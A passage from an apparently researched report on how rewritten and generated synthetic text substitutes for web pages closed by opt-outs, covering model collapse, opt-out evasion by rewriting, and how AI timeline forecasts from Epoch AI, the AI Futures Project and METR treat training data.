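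*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, compared rewritten text with both repeated text and new text. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens.

| Training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus continuations by a model | 46.2% |
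| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus summaries by a model | 46.7% |
| 10 billion tokens of web text, plus DatologyAI's rewrites | 50.4% |

Even crude synthetic text matched 10 billion tokens of new web text in this experiment. But the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it could add facts that the web text lacked. DatologyAI sells its rewriting system, which is a reason to give more weight to the table's results for the simple methods than to those for the company's own.

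Rewriting can also make useful training text out of pages that a quality filter would discard. *From Data to Device* (2026), a study of a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, reports that rewritten versions of poor pages were as good for training as pages that had originally scored higher. Filters discard at least 70% of the raw web, by the estimates in the fourth section. Recovering even a small part of that would add more text than today's opt-outs remove, though it might not cover the same subjects.

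### How much rewritten text is best?

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With plenty of training data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text, so it worked as a supplement, not a replacement. A frontier developer would probably see a smaller speed-up, because Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web pages. Some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up text that a good filter would have removed.

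The newest scaling study adds the cost of rewriting to the calculation. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, predict loss from the law

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are those of the Chinchilla law. R is the fraction of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of unique natural tokens. E(R) is the part of the loss that a larger model or longer training can't remove, which now depends on the mixture, and F is a penalty for repeating natural text. The total compute is

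C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. That model takes about two operations per parameter to process each token of the original and two more to write each token of the new version.

When natural text was plentiful, the best share of rewritten text rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model on text that a 1.7-billion-parameter model had partly rewritten. By their formula, the rewriting added less than 2% to the compute. The table shows prediction error in bits per byte, where lower is better.

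| Text to predict | Trained without rewrites | Trained with 32% rewrites | Rewriting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| Scientific papers | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.764 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The new model did better than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, so the rewriter's ability did not limit the new model's. But a third of the average improvement came from code, which the rewriter had been trained on and the web text mostly lacked. The rewrites made no difference on ordinary web pages. A forecaster who used the average would greatly overestimate how well the rewrites replace missing web text.

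A second experiment more closely resembles the situation of a developer that has run out of text. Roberts and colleagues limited the supply to 5 billion tokens and used rewriters the same size as the new model, each trained once on those same tokens. The rewriters' only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, used to train them to follow the rewriting instructions. Mixtures with rewrites still reached a lower loss than repetition alone at every model size, up to 3 billion parameters.

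With enough compute for 24 passes over the original text, the best mixture for the largest model was 71% rewrites. By the formula above, that is about 58 billion rewritten tokens and 4.7 passes over the originals. This is about as many passes as were useful in the previous section's experiments, and rewrites replaced the rest. On question-answering tests, however, repeating the originals alone worked better up to a budget of six passes. The gains from rewriting were also smaller with a different web collection, DCLM, so they depend partly on which pages a developer starts with.

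A frontier developer would need few rewrites to make up the number of tokens lost to today's opt-outs. In the third section's high case, it would lose 12% of its text. Replacing all of that text with rewrites by a 3-billion-parameter model would add about 0.01% to the compute needed to train a 2-trillion-parameter model. *BeyondWeb* found little benefit from using a larger model for the rewriting.

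### Writing new text from topics

A developer can also generate text from a list of topics instead of existing pages. Software combines each topic with an audience and a format, such as a chemistry lesson for teenagers, and prompts a model to write the text. A filter then removes failed outputs and near-duplicates. Cosmopedia, an open collection made this way, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories.

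Kang and colleagues generated textbooks from keywords and outlines, a method that relies more on what the generating model already knows. Models trained only on those textbooks did much worse than models trained on web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did. DatologyAI found that summaries of ordinary web pages worked almost as well as Cosmopedia (46.7% against 47.1%), which suggests that much of Cosmopedia's benefit came from packing information into fewer words.

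A model asked to write millions of documents also tends to repeat itself. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes one remedy. The developers chose features of each prompt independently, such as the concept and the type of task, which gave about 66 billion possible prompts for programming alone. Even so, when they selected 8.1 million of their hardest maths problems, judged by the length of a model's solutions, more than half involved determining whether a large number was prime.

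*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs, combines topic lists with real sources. The company had models write questions, answers and reasoning from passages in 58,698 Wikipedia articles, producing about 80 billion tokens. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, to teach the trained model not to answer everything confidently. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this collection came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests, using a small fraction of the training text. It fell well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, which PleIAs attributes to the limited set of sources. Generating more versions of an article doesn't add information beyond what the article and the generating model already contain.

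### Solutions that a computer can check

For some problems, a developer can verify synthetic text before training on it:

1. Collect or generate problems with checkable answers.
2. Have a model attempt each one, several times if necessary.
3. Run a program that compares the answer with a known result, or tests the code that the model wrote.
4. Keep the successful attempts as training text.

A program can calculate that the first 50 odd numbers add up to 2,500 and reject any solution with a different answer. But this check doesn't show whether a solution reached 2,500 by sound reasoning or by luck. A proof checker is stricter because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

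PleIAs generated arithmetic problems by taking about 3,000 templates, changing the numbers at random and recalculating each answer. For harder programming tasks, the *K2-Horizon* developers ran hidden tests on each attempt by the model. When it failed, a second model that could see the reference solution gave it hints without revealing the answer. The hints raised the share of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 54% to 73%.

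Yet the same developers left most of their synthetic pretraining text unchecked. They argue that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict checking would discard these and make the collection less varied. That is plausible for pretraining, where the model learns to predict each token, but they don't report a comparison with a verified version of the same text.

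*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes how to turn pretraining documents into maths problems with answers. According to Roberts and colleagues, models trained on this data improved little after about 300 billion tokens.

Verified solutions could speed up progress in mathematics and programming even if the supply of web text stopped growing. But they are a poor substitute for most of the pages that owners have closed, because no program can calculate facts such as what a minister said yesterday or how many patients recovered in a drug trial.

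### Does training on model output make later models worse?

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. Rare content disappeared first, and after several generations the output was partly nonsense. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was much smaller.

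Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't delete the old web each time they train a model. When the researchers kept the real data and added each generation's synthetic data to it, their language models did not get steadily worse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

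For example, suppose we estimate a population's average height by measuring 100 people. If individual heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the estimate will typically be wrong by 10/√100 = 1 cm. We then generate 100 artificial heights around that estimate, make a new estimate, and repeat. If each new batch replaces the last, each adds an error of the same size, and the typical error after k batches, including the original measurements, is √k cm. If we keep every batch, the newest is only 1/k of the data, so its error is scaled down by a factor of k. The typical error is then √(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/k²) cm, which never exceeds 1.29 cm.

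| Generation | Each batch replaces the last | All batches kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| 2 | 1.4 cm | 1.1 cm |
| 10 | 3.2 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 100 | 10 cm | 1.3 cm |

The last column also shows the limits of the reply. Keeping all the data prevents a disaster, but the error never falls below the original 1 cm. By the tenth generation we have 1,000 heights, and if all of them were real measurements, the error would have fallen to 0.3 cm.

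Rare facts are more easily lost than averages. If a fact appears in one document out of 100, a new batch of 100 documents generated in the same proportions has a 37% chance of omitting it. If that happens, a developer that replaces the originals with the new batch loses the fact for good, while one that keeps the originals still has it.

As of 2026, much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, from any increase in error compared with training on real data alone to the disappearance of rare cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the result with training on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the last column of the table shows a collapse, because 1.2 cm is four times 0.3 cm. It doesn't show one if collapse means only errors that grow without limit.

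There is more agreement about replacing real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that replacing all real data makes a simple statistical model collapse, and argues that keeping even 1% makes a qualitative difference. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites work showing that stability depends on a high enough proportion of real data. It is still unclear what proportion a frontier model needs.

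Larger-scale experiments show little sign of general collapse, but they mostly cover a single generation. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from training on rephrased text, but mixtures with generated textbooks showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Damage may also vary across skills and languages. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that repeated training on synthetic instructions could strengthen a model's best skills and weaken its worst ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on communities with little text online, argues that synthetic text can easily swamp small languages and dialects.

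Frontier developers have kept their old archives, so forecasters shouldn't assume that their models will collapse. But opt-outs reduce the supply of new human writing, while synthetic text can grow without limit. The risk is greatest for recent and unusual subjects, which the archives barely cover.

### What synthetic data can't supply

A fact can get into synthetic text from the source document, from the generating model's training, or from a program's calculation. Suppose a hospital publishes a trial result in December 2026 on a page closed to AI training, and no other site reports it. Rephrasing open pages won't produce the result, a model trained earlier in the year won't have learned it, and no program can calculate it. A model may generate a plausible figure, but it would be right only by chance. The developer has to license the page, wait for an open site to report the result, or rely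 on live search.

Older facts are easier to recover. A model trained on a newspaper's archive before the site closed may reproduce some of its facts in new text, and another developer can train on that text without having the archive. The *K2-Horizon* developers generated much of their maths text with models from Alibaba and OpenAI. Text generated this way could also include facts from closed pages, along with any mistakes the first model makes in recalling them. Opt-outs therefore disadvantage newcomers less than they would if the archives were the only source of those facts.

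Rewriting also loses details. The German project's rewrites had 13% fewer tokens than the originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for original web documents. Much of what disappears is padding, but a model told to write a clean encyclopedia article may also drop a dosage or an exception that made the page useful. Developers can reduce this loss by also training on the original, as Maini and colleagues did, but they need access to it.

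Synthetic text may be better at restoring a model's ability to recognise false claims. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, this ability got worse when a model was trained without opted-out pages. Maini and colleagues' paraphrases raised scores on TruthfulQA from 34.1% to 40.6%. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that paraphrases would close the gap, but it makes a forecast of permanent damage less convincing.

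### Does rewriting a page get around its opt-out?

A developer has to copy a page before a model can rewrite it. If the owner's robots.txt file bars the crawler, fetching the page for rewriting breaks the rule just as fetching it for training does. In the European Union, a developer who argued that rewriting isn't text mining couldn't rely on the exception for mining and would need another legal basis for the copy.

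The shared signal of October 2026 leaves more room for evasion because it restricts training but not crawling. A developer could fetch a page, have a model rewrite it, and say that it had trained only on the rewrite. This would defeat the signal's purpose, but it would be hard to prove that the developer had done it. Copyright protects a page's wording but not the facts in it, so a thorough rewrite may contain nothing the owner could recognise as copied.

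Software has the same difficulty. The *K2-Horizon* developers searched for overlapping runs of words to keep test questions out of their training text, but they acknowledge that this method misses paraphrases and translations. A publisher looking for its articles in a rewritten collection would run into the same problem.

Rewrites made before a site's owner opted out may be the largest gap. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduced FinePhrase, a 486-billion-token collection of rewritten pages from FineWeb-Edu. Sites that had opted out by January 2025 supplied 8% of FineWeb-Edu. A developer could delete those sites' pages from its copy of FineWeb-Edu and still train on their contents through FinePhrase, perhaps without realising it. To honour the opt-outs fully, it would need the web address of every rewritten page's source and would have to apply the same filter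 to both collections.

### AI-written pages on the open web

Developers also collect synthetic text unintentionally, because people publish AI-written pages and crawlers pick them up. Roberts and colleagues limited such text in their experiments by using only web pages archived before 2023. A frontier developer can't easily do the same, because it would lose several years of news and research, and opt-outs have already removed the most text from those years.

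Opt-outs raise the AI-written share of the text that remains open if publishers of human-written pages opt out more often than publishers of AI-written ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI writes half of all new pages and none of their publishers opt out. If publishers close 12% of the human-written pages, the AI-written share of open text rises from 50% to 53%. In a field where they close 60%, it rises to 71%. So the effect is small overall, but it could be serious for news, where about 60% of reputable sites block at least one AI crawler.

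Automatic quality filters may not detect the change. AI-written pages are often tidy and well organised, and filters for educational text score those qualities highly. The proportion of FineWeb's text that passed such a filter rose after 2022, as the second section described. AI writing could explain part of that rise, though nobody has shown that it does. A page can pass the filter and still repeat an error from another AI-written page.

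AI-written pages aren't always harmful to a developer. An AI-written summary of a closed news story may put its facts on an open site, as human-written copies do. Such summaries become a problem when several sites repeat the same mistake and the article that would have corrected it is closed.

### How much synthetic text do current models use?

*K2-Horizon* gives the clearest recent figure. About 10 trillion (45%) of the 22 trillion tokens used to train most of its models were synthetic. Most of this text taught mathematics, programming, planning and other forms of reasoning, and little of it substituted for news or reference pages.

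Other developers disclose less. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* describes one pipeline that turns existing documents into reasoning and agent data and another that generates text on chosen topics, but it doesn't give the total amount of synthetic data. Moonshot doesn't give a total for Kimi K2 either. The leading closed developers keep their training data mixtures secret, although *BeyondWeb* lists Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using synthetic data or benefiting from it.

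Some open collections already contain more rewritten than original text. The data that the K2-Horizon team prepared from recent versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a filtered web collection, included about 1.2 trillion tokens of original pages and at least 4 trillion tokens of rewrites and generated questions. Developers who download such collections can use a lot of synthetic text without generating any themselves.

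The K2-Horizon team also found evidence that web text becomes more important as models grow. In tests at 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture rich in instruction data averaged 40.5% and one rich in web text averaged 36.6%. The team's scaling laws predicted the opposite order at 31 billion parameters, with 57.4% for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1% for the other. That prediction extrapolates to about 340 times the largest amount of training text used to fit the laws, and the web category includes some rewritten pages. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a frontier developer can keep raising the synthetic share without hurting performance.

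### Have opt-outs pushed developers towards synthetic data?

*It's All Training* makes the most direct case for a link between web restrictions and the use of synthetic data. It says in its introduction that site owners have taken countermeasures against AI scraping, and that most labs have responded by adding other sources, including synthetic data. This is PleIAs's account of the industry, not a frontier developer's statement about its own decisions.

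Developers usually give reasons other than web restrictions for using synthetic data. Moonshot's report on *Kimi K2* cites the limited supply of high-quality human text, a shortage that opt-outs could worsen but did not create. The *K2-Horizon* developers wanted material that the web has always lacked, such as detailed reasoning. DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although conversation is one of the main uses of language models. PleIAs itself also wanted control over which facts and languages its models learned.

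The timing also suggests that opt-outs weren't the original reason researchers turned to synthetic data. Microsoft researchers described their textbook-style training data in June 2023, two months before websites could block GPTBot by name. Maini and colleagues' experiments used C4, a web dataset from 2019.

The amount of synthetic text is also much larger than the estimated loss from opt-outs. In the third section's central case, a developer loses 1.8% of its text to opt-outs, or about 0.4 trillion tokens from a collection of 22 trillion. K2-Horizon's developers used 25 times that much synthetic text. If they had mainly wanted to replace closed pages, we would also expect more synthetic text about current events and medicine, and less about prime numbers.

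Cost is a stronger explanation for why developers rewrite pages. Maini and colleagues generated about 3 million tokens an hour on one Nvidia A100 chip. If an hour on that chip costs $2, a million tokens cost less than a dollar, compared with about $37,500 under HarperCollins's licence. A developer would therefore have good reason to rewrite pages it already had even if no website had refused access. But the low price doesn't help with text the developer doesn't have, because the model needs source text to rewrite.

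Opt-outs may still influence some decisions to use synthetic data, especially by developers who honour refusals strictly or have no old archives. Forecasters should assume that most of the growth in synthetic data would have happened anyway. Otherwise, they will credit opt-outs with progress that had other causes.

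## How much do current forecasts depend on new web text?

Most current forecasts of AI capability have no separate term for training data, so they reflect web text only through its contribution to the past trend. Omitting the term is partly justified, because much of the progress since late 2024 has come from methods that need little new text. But those methods start from a pretrained model, so a shortage of text could still slow progress, and most forecasts would not predict the slowdown.

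### Data as one of four limits

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the largest training run possible by 2030, with a separate limit for each of four inputs.

| Limit | Largest possible run (FLOP) | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Electricity for data centres across the US |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Advanced packaging and memory |
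| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Usable text, images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Delays inside and between chips |

Latency sets a limit because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time.

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second. Its estimate for data had by far the widest range, from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, a factor of 50. The compute that a training set can support grows with the square of its size, so the range in FLOP is wider still, at more than 3,000-fold.

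Much of the width of that range comes from images and video. The report's illustration of the high end starts with 2,000 trillion tokens of text and 4,000 trillion of images and video. It then doubles the total to account for growth by 2030, discards 80% as poor quality, and counts the rest ten times, once for each training pass.

Web text alone would not be enough for the headline training run. Epoch AI calculated that the whole indexed web could support a run of up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size that would be reached in about five years if training compute grew fourfold a year. The headline run is 2.5 times as large, so the forecast already relied on other kinds of data or on repeating data. The range did not include synthetic data, which was another possible source. The report gave a speculative estimate that generating a synthetic training set of equal quality would take about as much compute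 as training on it. That would double the total compute, an increase equal to six months of growth at the fourfold rate.

The report also judged that copyright was unlikely to reduce the supply of text by much, because individual bloggers rarely have the means to sue and big publishers can sell licences. It warned that restrictions might affect books and reputable news most, which is roughly what later counts of opt-outs showed. It did not give a separate figure for the loss from copyright.

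Epoch AI gave data a smaller role in its 2025 successor, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as those of 2025. The report names three main things that could break the trend: a change in investment or regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and AI taking over AI research. A data shortage isn't on the list, even though the report says public human text could plausibly run out before 2027.

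Epoch AI's reason is that developers can increasingly use compute to make data. OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 37 trillion a year, roughly the size of the largest training set any developer has disclosed. Most of that output was presumably unsuitable for training, so the comparison shows only that developers can produce enough text. Epoch AI doesn't discuss opt-outs in the report's section on data, but it says that data a model can find by searching will become less important to collect. That would lower the training value of many pages closed to training crawlers, if their owners still admit search crawlers.

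### Forecasts built on the speed of AI research

The most detailed public simulation of AI research is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. It has three stages:

1. AI systems get better at programming until a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its AI tools. The group calls an AI at this level an automated coder.
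2. They get better at choosing experiments and learning from them, until they match the best human researcher and can do all AI research themselves.
3. They go on improving AI without human researchers, until they approach the limits of intelligence.

The model implicitly ties progress in data to progress in algorithms, so a shortage of data can't slow the simulation the way a shortage of compute for experiments can. Eli Lifland, a co-author, listed this among the model's weaknesses and guessed that modelling data would "lengthen timelines a bit", at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on fully. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, compared with late 2030 in the model. That gap also allowed for unknown mistakes in the model, so the part due to data was probably well under a year and a half.

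In August 2026 the AI Futures Project repeated this caveat and introduced a new way to date the automated coder. It uses coding uplift, U, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If U − 1 doubles every T months, then

Months to go = T × log₂((U at the goal − 1) / (U now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, estimated a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the goal and a doubling time of five months. The formula then gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date around May 2028. The formula has no term for text, so a shortage could affect the result only through the doubling time, T. Each month added to T would delay the date by a little over four months.

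The project's forecasts also explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it. A court order to delete pages collected from sites that refuse AI training would arguably violate that assumption, so the forecasts leave out the legal scenario in which opt-outs would matter most.

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

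The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

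Lifland and colleagues compared several methods:

| Method | Human AI researchers replaceable by |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

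None of these methods has a separate term for data, but forecasts of faster progress depend more on the AI Futures Model's assumption about data. If algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, data must also improve 1.7 times as fast to keep pace. Faster AI research won't lead people to write more web pages, so the extra improvement has to come from synthetic data, practice tasks or methods that learn more from each token. Automated researchers may well find such methods, but the model assumes they will.

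METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. It starts from current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress, and its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Those rates include any contribution from more or better text but don't separate it out.

METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete combines the effects of text, compute, algorithms and everything else that changed into a single slope. Forecasting platforms let each forecaster decide how much new text matters. For example, a long-running Metaculus question about the first general AI system sets four conditions, including a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car. A forecaster who expects a data shortage can only enter a later date, and readers of the average forecast can't tell how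 many forecasters did so for that reason.

### Progress that needs little new web text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software makes whatever led to success more likely. If a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, the developer needs problems but not written solutions. DeepSeek trained R1 this way, which is why R1 needed so little human-written text.

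Few developers publish how they divide compute between pretraining and later stages, but judging by the available figures, the later share seems to have risen quickly in 2025. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 GPU hours to turn its V3 model into R1, roughly 5.5% of the 2.7 million or so it used to pretrain V3. At the end of 2025, it reported that post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. In July 2025, xAI said it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at pretraining scale.

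If xAI's description means an equal split, half of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went into pretraining. By the square-root rule from the first section, the best training set for that much compute is about 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. A shift towards reinforcement learning therefore reduces the need for text even while total compute grows.

Kokotajlo thought this shift had probably caused the faster progress since 2024, and expected the effect to fade. A developer that raises reinforcement learning from a tenth of its training compute to half increases it fivefold without using more compute in total. Shifting the remaining half can at most double it. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute. In December 2025 Kokotajlo therefore thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

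No slowdown had appeared by the second half of 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by 15 points a year in August, slightly above its average since the first reasoning models. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or something else had replaced it as the source of gains, such as AI's help with research. If reinforcement learning reaches its limit, developers may have to return to pretraining for further gains, and forecasts would then depend more on text than they do now.

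Developers can also use more compute when a model runs, known as inference, by letting it reason for longer or try several approaches and choose the best. Epoch AI estimates that tenfold more compute for inference can make up for about tenfold less in training. A company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same quality with 10 for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. Because such imbalances waste compute, Epoch AI expects companies to keep both at a similar order of magnitude. Inference reportedly accounts for 60–80% of the total.

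Inference has kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI reported in November that capacity for running AI agents had increased 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had increased 2.6-fold.

AI agents could also become a source of data. Kokotajlo lists inefficient use of data among the limitations of current AI that seem especially plausible. Learning from the experience of all the agents in use might compensate for this. Companies with many customers would have most of this data, and website opt-outs wouldn't affect it.

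### Later training still starts from a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for 64 attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
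| 1% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 0 |

A pretrained model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts gives the training software a success to learn from in about half of its batches of attempts, while a model that solves it once in ten thousand almost never does. A modest weakness in pretraining could therefore prevent later training from teaching the model to solve some hard problems, unless the developer finds easier problems that lead up to them.

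Epoch AI cites a study by Yue and colleagues (2025) as early evidence of such a limit. The study compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After training, the models were more likely to solve a problem on one attempt. But when both versions had many attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems in total. Training seemed to make the models find solutions more reliably without teaching them to solve new kinds of problem. Learning from a stronger model's output did extend what a model could solve.

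This is the best direct evidence that the pretrained model sets a ceiling, but it comes from training runs far smaller than frontier runs in 2026. A longer run on more varied tasks might build up new skills step by step. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from any human games, so trial-and-error learning is not always limited to what people have written. However, those games give complete feedback on every result, unlike most work that people do with language.

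The history of reasoning models also suggests that pretraining matters. Epoch AI points out that researchers had expected better use of inference compute for some time, but that it arrived only once models were large enough for reinforcement learning on reasoning to work. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, an AI Futures Project author, mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce above-trend progress that year. The phrase suggests that developers had yet to realise some of the gains available from pretraining. If the rumour is true, part of 2026's progress came from pretraining, the stage that uses the most web text.

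However, opt-outs weaken a pretrained model more in some subjects than in others. Fan and colleagues found the clearest loss in medicine, not in maths or science. Reinforcement learning works best in maths and programming, so it mostly builds on the abilities that opt-outs affect least. Closed pages matter more in medicine and current events, where reinforcement learning also works less well because a program can check fewer of the answers.

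A developer could settle the question by pretraining two large models, one with the opted-out pages and one without, and then giving both the same reinforcement learning. If the performance gap between them shrank, the later training would be making up for the missing pages. If it grew, current forecasts would be underestimating the effect of opt-outs. No such test seems to have been published.

### Earlier warnings of a data limit

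In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that compute keeps growing while there is only one internet. A month later Elon Musk said that AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training in 2024.

Musk's claim doesn't fit the evidence. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by then contained less than a tenth of the estimated stock of usable text, and according to Transformer, Musk's own company later trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model.

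Sutskever's prediction has held up better because it was mainly about methods. In his talk, he named agents, synthetic data and more inference compute as possible successors to pretraining. Developers expanded all three in 2025 and 2026 while continuing to pretrain models. People who took the talk as a forecast of slower progress were wrong.

Forecasters who allowed for a slowdown have since moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. In August, the group judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up research as much as it did five months later in the scenario.

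The AI Futures Model's forecasts of how much AI would speed up progress were poor. Even in its most aggressive forecast from August, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November was less than 4%. Errors that large in the model's main quantity make it too imprecise to show the effect of a 2% loss of text.

### Why fast progress doesn't prove that data are plentiful

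Progress can continue through a shortage of text if other improvements are large enough. The best score on the Epoch index has been rising by 14 points a year. Suppose, very roughly, that pretraining contributes 6 of those points, which is how much models without reasoning training gain each year. If a shortage halved that contribution, the best score would still rise by 11 points a year. Without a record of what would have happened with more text, forecasters could easily conclude from this fast progress that nothing was wrong.

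Restrictions on web data might also raise companies' costs before they affect test scores. By Epoch AI's estimate of the tradeoff between training and inference, a company with a slightly weaker model can get the same answers by using more compute on each one. It can also pay for licences, rewrite old pages or commission new practice problems. Charts of test results don't show the money and compute used in these ways, which could have gone into further improvements.

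Forecasters also pay most attention to programming and AI research, where progress depends least on web pages closed to AI crawlers. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and coding uplift measures only programming. Scores on these measures could keep rising even as models fall behind on recent medical findings or local news. Forecasters can reasonably ignore most opt-outs when predicting when AI will automate its own research, but not when predicting how well it will answer a doctor's questions.

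The table sets out how each forecast deals with data.

| Forecast | Headline date | Role of data | Are opt-outs considered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) | Run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP feasible by 2030 | One of four limits | Discusses copyright, without a separate figure |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* (2025) | Run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Human text may run out, but other data can replace it | Not in its section on data |
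| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Mid-2032 (Lifland's median) | Tied to algorithms; Lifland adds time for a possible shortage | No |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder around May 2028 (Kokotajlo's figures in the simple formula) | Same as in December 2025 | No |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Human AI researchers replaceable in 2027 | No separate term in the methods compared | No |
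| METR, eight-parameter model (2026) | Over 99% of AI research automated in late 2032 | Hidden in algorithmic progress | No |
| METR, length of tasks (2026) | No single date; length doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 | Hidden in the trend | No |

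## How far would wider opt-outs move the dates?

Today's opt-outs make training sets reach the limit of usable text one to seven weeks sooner and delay later advances in capability by about three weeks at most. If large web platforms refused AI training by default, the delay could reach three months. A delay of around a year would probably require a law that made developers get permission first and delete the pages they already hold.

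No published forecast seems to include this calculation, so these are original estimates. They depend on the assumptions stated below, and a reader who disagrees with one can substitute a different value.

### How much sooner would the text run out?

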